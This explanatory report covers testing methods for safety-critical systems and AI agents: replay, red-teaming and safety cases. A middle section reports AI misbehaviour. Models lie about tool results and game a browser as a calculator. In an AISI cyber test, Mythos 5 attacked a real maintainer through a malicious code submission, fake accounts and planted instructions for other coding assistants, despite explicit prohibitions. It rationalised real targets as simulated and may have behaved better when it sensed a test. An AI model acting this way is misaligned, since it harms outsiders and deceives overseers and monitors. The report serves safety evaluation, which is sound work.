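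Uber's engineers also tested a later version of their software on the crash. They reported that it recognised her as a pedestrian about 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that the later version would have handled that crash, but weaker evidence about other crashes, because the engineers knew about this one when they changed the software.

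### Keeping replays away from live equipment

Realistic test data can be dangerous if people or machines treat it as live. On 9 November 1979, test data made screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) and other US command centres, including one at the Pentagon, show a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

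Exercise data simulating a Soviet strike had entered the live warning system, which displayed it as a real attack. Replaying recorded data carries the same risk, because its inputs also look just like those of a real emergency. The direct check of the sensors worked as an independent protection layer because the test data had not reached them. NORAD later set up a facility for testing its software away from the operational system.

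The vessel's replay computer needs the same isolation as the red team's rig. In particular, it must not be able to send readings to the control room's screens. Every replayed message should carry a mark that makes live equipment reject it, and the test screens should look different from the ones operators use. When engineers have to use real equipment, as in relay playback, a second person should check that they have disconnected it before the test and reconnected it afterwards.

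Replayed data also has to stay out of the plant's archive. If last winter's 148 °C reading were saved there under today's date, engineers might count it as a new near miss or retrain the AI on it as if the cooling had got worse.

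## Replaying recorded sessions of language-model agents

A language-model agent is easier to replay than a reactor controller in one respect, because nearly everything it receives and sends is text. A saved session can record the instructions, the messages and the result of every command exactly as the agent saw them, but not the effects that a different action would have had on files, websites and people.

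OpenAI replays ordinary conversations in bulk to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, replayed one very bad session hundreds of times to find out why it happened.

### Forecasting misbehaviour before a release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method, which has six steps:

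1. Engineers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. They remove the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. The new model writes its own reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live service.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
5. The engineers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and a separate model uses it to count the bad replies. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
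6. After the release, the same grader counts bad replies in real conversations, and the engineers compare the two figures.

Each replay ends after one new reply, so replay divergence between the user's recorded messages and the new model's answers cannot build up. This also means the method can't show how a conversation would have continued. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments, but this did not noticeably improve their forecasts.

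The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern harmful content, such as help with violent crime. Most of the rest concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data, and the team left out business customers and conversations with attached files. The forecasts may not hold for the users and conversations that were excluded.

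For three of the models, the team made its forecasts after the fact. For the newest, GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts before the release, improved the replay software afterwards, and registered new forecasts before looking at the results, so the final forecasts were blind but not strictly made in advance.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI already had another way to predict changes in failure rates, by giving each new model real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on harmful content, using the 13 cases where the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

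This comparison covers only thirteen cases. The difficult prompts failed to predict the direction of change in six of them. Three of those six concerned extremist content, on which the prompts drew no unsafe replies from any of the models and so gave no prediction. When smaller changes are included, replay predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

Forecasting the size of a rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically come out as about 15 or 7. That sounds good until one compares it with the laziest possible forecast, which is that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. Replay came closer than this in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was no better. A few of the categories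 show why:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | Old model's rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning says are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

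Replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, while the lazy forecast would have missed it. But replay's errors in the last two rows outweighed its gains in the other categories. Replay did better than the lazy forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times. Developers most want to know about these changes, though nobody can tell beforehand which categories will have them.

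Calculator hacking means that the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Replay predicted that this would become rarer, but its rate tripled, and the forecast was 21 times too low. The same behaviour is also the best evidence that the audit in step 4 works. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when Williams and colleagues later ran the audit on a simulated release of that model, the audit found it. As far as they know, this was the only new kind of misbehaviour in the period, so the audit has passed one test, on a fairly common failure.

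### Why the replay environment caused the largest errors

A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of the live service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and compared the result with what it had originally done. The model and the conversations were the same, so any mismatch had to come from the replay environment. They also replayed GPT-5.4 on its predecessor's conversations, in the same environment, to isolate the effect of using different conversations.

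The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

People probably asked GPT-5.4 for much the same things as they had asked the previous model, and any changes in their requests affected only the conversations where they occurred. A fault in the replay environment, however, can affect every reply. For example, if the browser works slightly differently in the replay, a model may stop misusing it altogether. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was that their replays ran through different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this.

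OpenAI treats this as good news, because engineers can repair an environment more easily than they can predict what users will do. That seems right for a series of similar models, but it may not hold when a product gains a major new ability, since people will then ask for things that don't appear in old conversations.

Outsiders can also use the method, though less accurately. When Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

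### Replays that do not look like tests

Written tests tend to look like tests, so evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) is a serious problem for them. To measure it, Williams and colleagues showed complete sessions to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was real use or an evaluation. They also searched the tested model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) for signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) or was thinking about who might be checking its work.

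| Sessions | Detector calls it a test | Model suspects an alignment test | Model reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on a task | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a test of programming skill | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

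The detector was right 98.9–100% of the time on all the traditional tests. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. It wrongly flagged 5% of real conversations, largely ones in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

The two figures of about 5% show that replayed conversations look no more like tests to this detector than real ones do. But the detector judged one session at a time, without a real one for comparison, so a model might still be able to tell them apart. OpenAI ran the stricter side-by-side comparison on coding agents.

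### Simulating an agent's tools

A chat reply may need no tools, but an agent can use hundreds of commands in one session to read files, change code and contact other computers. Engineers replaying such a session usually can't restore every outside system to its state on the day of the recording. If they let an unreleased model act on live systems instead, it could do the damage they are trying to predict.

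OpenAI's answer was to have a second language model play the part of the tools. The agent issues a command, nothing happens, and the second model writes the response that the command would probably have produced. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used its coding agent, Codex. They gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that an identical command gets an identical response
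- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, where the simulator can run commands safely
- a database of commands and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

The original session also records where a service failed or a connection dropped, so the simulator can reproduce these interruptions. They are worth reproducing because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. The original session becomes less useful once the new agent takes a different route (replay divergence).

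A model acting as a judge then saw the real ending of a session and a simulated one, in random order, and had to pick the real one. The simulated ending passed as real 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is an impressive improvement, but the judge measured only whether responses looked real, so a false but plausible response would pass. The more useful check was to replay GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, as with the chat data, and this produced failure rates close to the real ones. The team also used the method to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories of misbehaviour. The published results don't include real rates for GPT-5.5 to compare with those forecasts.

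### Failures too rare to sample

Replay can find a failure only if something in the sampled conversations provokes it. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A sample of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI says the lowest failure rate it could practically detect in its experiments was about one in 200,000 messages, and that red-teaming remains necessary for rarer failures.

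The lowest detectable rate is higher for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. This rules out only types that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies, and only if the audit never overlooks a type that appears at least ten times, which Williams and colleagues assumed but did not test.

They suggest that future versions could pick conversations that are more likely to go wrong, then correct the estimate for the selection bias. This still wouldn't help with a failure that depends on an ability the old model lacked.

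### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge in which AI agents had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the agents had real internet access so that they would have the tools an attacker would have. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards against hacking and had not told the agents to stay off the internet.

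In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions: Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that the intended victim might install. It submitted a malicious change to a stranger's open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. The attack failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm from it.

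AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. It could not at first tell whether Mythos 5 had recognised that the maintainer it targeted was a real person. The model had called the people it was attacking "personas" in its notes. AISI could replay the session with clearer information, which should stop the model if it had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise.

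### Replaying the attack with different facts

Long sessions outgrow the amount of text a model can take in, so the software regularly replaces the older part with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications in random combinations. Among them were that:

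- the agent was on the live public internet
- the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise
- the agent had found the maintainer only through a coincidence of names
- nothing in the simulated network used the maintainer's software, so the attack could not reach the hidden data
- the attack would affect real people

A model then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. As in OpenAI's agent replays, a language model with no internet access made up the response to every command. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 225 of these replays for each model, 25 at each of nine levels that ranged from no clarifications to all 16. They counted an attack as continuing if the model prepared, attempted or completed a harmful action against the maintainer.

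Mythos 5 continued in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which stated that the maintainers were real outsiders, but Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs. This section was in the agent's own notes, and a model might obey such an order more reliably if it came from the user or developer, as it normally would. Even so, 3 in 25 is a very high failure rate for an explicit prohibition.

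The researchers also stopped at the same point and asked Mythos 5 about the attack. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. So it could draw the right conclusion when asked, but it still attacked when left to continue the task.

Six of the seven models in this comparison showed the same gap between their answers and their actions. The exception, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

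When Mythos 5 claimed that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often poor. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on, although in 18 of 25 runs a second model judged that the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real.

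Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they can't be confident because they know too little about how Anthropic trained the model. Whatever its cause, motivated reasoning is a problem for any monitor that reads an agent's reasoning, because it makes the attack sound harmless. They note that, for this reason, Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident.

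*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes that incident and three others. In each, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the four by searching about 141,000 recorded sessions that it thought might have had internet access. It says it relied on an AI agent for this search because there were so many recordings and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. It later found the fourth in a set of recordings that the search had missed. It then screened about 481 million sessions for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged sessions, and found nothing else as serious.

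### Why newer models behaved better

AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios that resembled the incident and tested eight models on them. A language model wrote the scenarios and simulated the outside world, so these were not recordings.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
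| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because training improved or because the newer models knew they were in a test. AISI raises the second concern cautiously, and Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they can't rule it out.

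They have good reason for that doubt. Mythos 5 considered whether it was being tested for alignment in only 2% of the runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. In the replays of the incident, models that suspected such a test generally did not attack. The newer models mostly gave scope or harm as their reason for stopping, which is what better training should produce, but a model that expected researchers to read its reasoning might write the same thing. Both explanations may be partly true, and AISI's results are not enough to separate them. Replays that models mistake for ordinary work, as they seem to do with OpenAI's, would test the newer models more fairly.

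GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite problem. In 89% of its runs, its output correctly described the responses to its commands as fabricated, so it might not have behaved as badly on the real internet. But Mythos 5's output had wrongly described its target as simulated during the real incident. The researchers therefore recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence even when the model's output describes the setting as a simulation.

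The replays and the invented scenarios also gave different results for the same models. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 scenarios, yet it often continued the attack in the replays. Part of the difference is that in the replays, preparing an attack was enough to count as continuing it. The replays also began with the attack half done, with a fake account open and a deceptive message already posted, so even a model that would never have started the attack had to decide whether to continue it. A replay of another model's session can therefore show how a new model handles a bad situation, but not how often it would get into one.

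### Agents that control equipment

Neither OpenAI's study nor AISI's involved a physical process. OpenAI tested chat and coding, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about tasks other than cybersecurity challenges. Parts of both methods should still work for, say, an AI agent that supervises the reactor vessel by reading its logs and choosing its set points.

The engineers could take moments from the agent's past sessions, remove its next action and let a new version choose one. They could then count the dangerous choices, publish a forecast and check it after the update. Before trusting the forecast, they should replay the current version on its own sessions, since OpenAI found the cause of its worst errors that way. They could also edit the sessions as AISI did. For example, if they add a note that the emergency cooling valve failed its last proof test, a sensible agent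 should become more careful with the temperature. Asking the agent whether a hot vessel with a broken valve is dangerous isn't enough, because Mythos 5 answered that kind of question correctly and then took the harmful action.

The sample size is a harder problem. An agent that makes a decision every five minutes makes about 105,000 a year, so recording 200,000 would take nearly two years. Most of those decisions would be nearly identical, made on quiet days. A failure at OpenAI's floor of one in 200,000 decisions would occur about once every two years at the vessel. If each one caused an excursion, the excursion rate would be about five times the conventional 0.1 a year.

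Language models are also poor at simulating a reactor. A model can write convincing error messages because it has seen many of them, but it may produce a plausible temperature that the vessel could never reach with the valve in its current position. The readings should come from a process simulator that engineers have checked against the real plant, while a language model could supply the operators' messages and maintenance reports. Neither study tested such a combination, so they don't show whether an agent would treat it as real, or how closely the agent's failure rates in the simulation would match those at a working plant.

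## Which failures each method finds, and what combining them adds

The table shows which of the nine classes of failure each method can contain or detect. A method counts as detecting a failure only if it can reveal the failure in time for engineers to fix it, and as blind to a failure if it will usually miss it.

| Failure | Protection layers | Red-teaming | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or hardware fault | Contain it, if they don't use the faulty part | Detects poor responses to injected faults | Detects poor responses to recorded faults |
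| Wrong response in ordinary conditions | Contain it | Detects the worst cases | Detects it |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Contain it, if instruments can measure the danger | Detects it, if the team can create the conditions | Blind |
| Drift | Contain it, unless they have drifted too | Blind, if the rig is out of date | Detects it in recent recordings |
| Regression after an update | Contain it | Detects it, if the team compares versions | Detects it |
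| Deliberate attack | Contain it, if the attacker can't reach them | Detects weaknesses | Blind to new attacks |
| Action outside instructions | Contain it, if the agent can't change them | Detects it, unless the agent recognises the test | Detects it, if it is common |
| Silent failure of a layer | Blind without proof tests | Blind in a simulator | Blind, unless the recording includes a demand |
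| Common-cause failure | Blind | Detects it, if the team injects the shared fault | Blind, unless it has happened before |

Protection layers do well against unfamiliar conditions. For example, the vessel's relief valve opens at a set pressure even if nobody foresaw the cause. But a red team has to be able to create the conditions, and a replay has to start from a recording of them.

Defending against an agent that acts outside its instructions also requires other kinds of layer. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists permission checks and sandboxes, which limit what an agent's commands can affect. These can stop an agent from raising an alarm limit even if nobody expected it to try.

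Red-teaming is best at finding rare and deliberate failures, since the adversary can directly create conditions that might not arise for years. It is weaker at finding ordinary mistakes. An adversary rewarded for pushing the vessel past 150 °C gets no reward for reporting that the controller closes the valve slightly too far in normal operation. Replay is better at finding such mistakes because it samples what actually happens. In OpenAI's comparison, for example, replayed conversations predicted large changes in failure rates better than deliberately difficult prompts did.

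The two methods also differ in how well they detect drift. A rig that engineers built two years ago still has clean cooling pipes, so a controller can pass every test on it while the real pipes fill with scale. Recent recordings include the effect of the scale.

Neither method is likely to find a rusted emergency valve, so the valve needs a proof test. A simulated valve opens unless someone programs it not to, and a recording of a night when nobody needed the valve contains no evidence of whether it would have opened.

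### Why different methods work better together

Red-teaming and replay seem to have opposite strengths. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out how much that is worth. They start from the fact that some faults are harder to find than others, and that the hard ones differ from method to method. For each possible fault i, let θ_A(i) be the chance that method A misses it and θ_B(i) the chance that method B does. If the methods work separately on each fault, the chance that a randomly chosen fault escapes both is

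average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to miss the same faults, and negative if each tends to find faults the other misses. It plays the same role as the correlation term in the formula for two checkers that share errors.

Suppose half the faults in the vessel's controller appear only in rare combinations of conditions and the other half appear on ordinary days. If red-teaming misses 10% of the rare faults and 90% of the ordinary ones, and replay does the reverse, each method alone misses half of all faults.

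| Methods | Rare faults missed | Ordinary faults missed | All faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and replay | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 9% |
| Red-teaming twice | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 41% |
| Two methods whose misses are independent | – | – | 25% |

The covariance is −0.16 in the first row and +0.16 in the second. A second red-team exercise mostly finds faults that the first already found. One exercise and one replay together miss 9% of faults, and red-teaming alone would take 17 exercises to get below that share.

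Littlewood and colleagues prove that repeating a method does worse than it would if the repetitions were independent, unless every fault is equally hard for the method to find. They also prove that when several methods are equally good, both when used once and when repeated, the best strategy is to divide effort among them as evenly as possible.

Engineers may care less about the number of faults than about how often those faults cause failures. The same formula works if they weight each fault by the number of failures it causes. For a hazardous process, they could also weight each fault by the harm it does.

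### An experiment with railway signals

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the theory with an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers planted eight faults they had seen at real signalling contractors in each of two simulated programs. They trained some computer science students to look for faults by reading the code and others to look by running tests. After exclusions, 27 code checkers and 36 testers remained.

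No student used both methods. The researchers counted how often each group missed each fault, and Littlewood and colleagues used these rates to calculate what different pairs would leave behind:

| Combination | Faults left in program 1 | Faults left in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code checks | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

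In both programs, the mixed pair left fewer faults undetected than either method used twice. In program 2 it also did better than independence would predict, because the two groups tended to miss different faults. For example, 94% of the testers missed one fault that only 15% of the checkers missed, and 81% of the checkers missed another that 28% of the testers missed. In program 1 the covariance was slightly positive, but mixing still helped.

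When a fault involved the labels for a train's route over particular sections of track, checkers missed it 70% of the time and testers 29%. For all other faults, checkers missed 33% and testers 55%. Engineers can use rates like these to plan tests of a new program if they can estimate its mix of fault types, without knowing its individual faults.

Such averages make using a method twice look more effective than it is, because they treat all faults of one type as equally hard to find. Littlewood and colleagues calculated from the averages that if route faults made up half the total, two rounds of testing would leave 19.2% of faults and the mixed pair 19.4%. With the rates for individual faults, two rounds of testing would leave about 23%, and the mixed pair would still leave about 19%.

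The experiment used students, small programs and faults that either method could in principle find, but a neural network controller may have faults that both methods always miss. If red-teaming and closed-loop replay run on the same simulator, and 20% of the controller's faults involve something the simulator can't represent, such as a blocked feed pipe, then both methods will miss at least 20% of the faults, however often engineers repeat them.

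### The missing measurements for AI controllers

To apply the theory to an AI controller, engineers would need to know how often each method misses each type of fault. None of the studies described so far measured this. Lee and colleagues ran both of their searches on the same simulator, and OpenAI compared forecasts of failure rates rather than the faults each method misses. AISI's replays and invented scenarios gave different results for the same models, which suggests that the methods find different things but doesn't show how much their findings overlap.

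Zheng and colleagues, whose research agenda covers vehicles, drones and robots, describe current assurance practice as fragmented and list combining evidence from different methods as an unsolved problem. In their proposed design, the runtime monitor uses failure modes and thresholds identified by testing. This is efficient, but it means one error can make both the tests and the monitor fail. If the simulated vessel heats more slowly than the real one, the red team will miss the fastest excursions and the monitor will switch too late to stop them.

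A plant could collect some of the missing data itself. Its engineers could make 20 faulty copies of the controller, for example by leaving plant start-ups out of the training data or restoring old versions with known bugs. One team could look for the faults by red-teaming and another by replay, without knowing what the faults were. Twenty faults would give only rough miss rates, but they would show whether the two teams found the same ones.

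### From an event to a regression test

The methods can also work in sequence, with each supplying material for the next:

1. The plant records an event, such as a takeover by the monitor, with everything needed to replay it.
2. Engineers replay it on the same version of the controller until they get the same commands.
3. The red team varies the event to find out how far the problem extends. If the controller failed when one pump stopped at 138 °C, they try other temperatures, a slower pump failure and a noisy probe.
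4. Engineers fix the cause. Until they have done so, they limit what the controller may do.
5. They keep the event and its most informative variations as a regression test, which every later version has to pass.

The third step is easy to skip because the second already gives engineers a failure to fix and a test of whether they have fixed it. But a fix tested only on the original event may work only for that event, much as KataGo learned to handle particular rings of stones.

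### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out while it picks up or drops off children. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on.

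By this account, the failure was a regression, and replay is well suited to finding those. Waymo could have run the new release on recordings of earlier stops for school buses. Open-loop replay would have been reliable until the new software moved off where the old software had stayed put, and that difference was the fault. Waymo doesn't say in the filing whether it ran such a test. The update may not explain everything. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October, it thought earlier incidents were likely, partly because the cars were driving about two million miles a week.

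Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers looking into a rise in such events found the cause, and on 30 October the company decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. After what Waymo calls successful validation, the fix reached all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, with the last car repaired eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December.

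Waymo believed the fix made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of the 19 violations the district had recorded came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November.

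Later violations are harder to explain that way. In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Another two or three violations followed, a district official told School Transportation News (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). Using different buses was a sensible way to vary the event, but the parking lot probably had little of the traffic found around a bus on a main road. Waymo told The Independent that it had collected data with the district on light patterns and conditions, which suggests recognising the signals may have been part of the remaining problem.

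A later case involved a different kind of failure. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and the agency has not yet determined the cause.

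A regression test made from the September events could miss this failure. The car had stopped correctly, but the remote assistant who was supposed to resolve the uncertainty gave it the wrong answer. A red team could have found this in advance only by treating the remote assistants as part of the system and giving the car wrong answers. Engineers can now replay the January event with the answer changed to "Yes" to check whether the car would have stayed where it was.

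By late January, the district had counted 23 violations, some of them after the recall (Education Week, 2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

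That shows the problem continued, but not that it got worse or stayed as bad, because the period after the fix was much longer than the eight weeks before it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that outsiders can't calculate the rate because NHTSA has kept the total confidential. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Both can be true if most of the later incidents happened over the winter. The cars had received 12 citations in about seven weeks in the autumn of 2025. Several months of school without one would therefore be good evidence of improvement, provided the districts were still recording violations as carefully, but it wouldn't show which change was responsible.

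The largest gap in Waymo's response was in containment. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the road for about four hours each morning and each afternoon on school days, and Waymo refused. In later recalls, it did restrict its cars while it worked on a repair. NHTSA records that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026 because cars might drive into standing water, and that it restricted freeway driving because cars might enter closed construction zones. Keeping the cars away from school buses would have cost Waymo some business, but it would have prevented the January violation without anyone having to know about the remote assistants.

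### Safety cases

The validation of Waymo's fix could support the claim that cars no longer drive on because they seem to be blocking the bus. The public needed evidence for the broader claim that the cars stay stopped for school buses, which also depends on how well they recognise the lights and on what the remote assistants tell them. A safety case makes such gaps between evidence and claims easier to see. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

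Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Under this approach, the regulator sets safety goals, and the operator has to show how its system meets them. Other British industries, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988, followed after their own disasters.

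Habli and colleagues divide the case for an AI system into linked arguments that need different evidence. Backup equipment, monitoring and human oversight support the argument about the whole system. For a model built for one purpose, the evidence comes mainly from its training and test data, while for a general-purpose model it comes from evaluations, independent audits and red-teaming. A short version for the reactor vessel might contain these claims:

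| Claim | Main evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller causes at most one excursion a year | Three years of operation without one | A new version of the controller |
| The trip fails at most once in 100 demands | Pooled proof tests of identical trips | A different valve or less careful maintenance |
| The alarm, trip and relief valve fail independently | Separate probes and an analysis of shared causes | An AI agent that gains access to the alarm settings |
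| The latest version handles past disturbances at least as well as the previous one | Replay of every recorded disturbance | Simulated temperatures that stray too far from the recordings |
| Engineers have dealt with every known way to overheat the vessel | The red team's report and retest | A new attack |

Each piece of evidence supports only the claim in its own row. For example, the red team's report can't support the claim about excursions per year, and the proof tests can't support the claim of independence, since two layers that each pass 300 separate tests may still share a probe.

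Habli and colleagues acknowledge that writing a safety case can turn into a paper exercise, a problem that a review highlighted after the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. They also accept that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them mainly because they seem sensible. The last column of the table partly guards against the paper exercise, if someone at the plant is responsible for checking it. When engineers install a new version of the controller, that person should withdraw the claim about excursions until the new version has its own record, and the plant should rely on its protection layers in the meantime.
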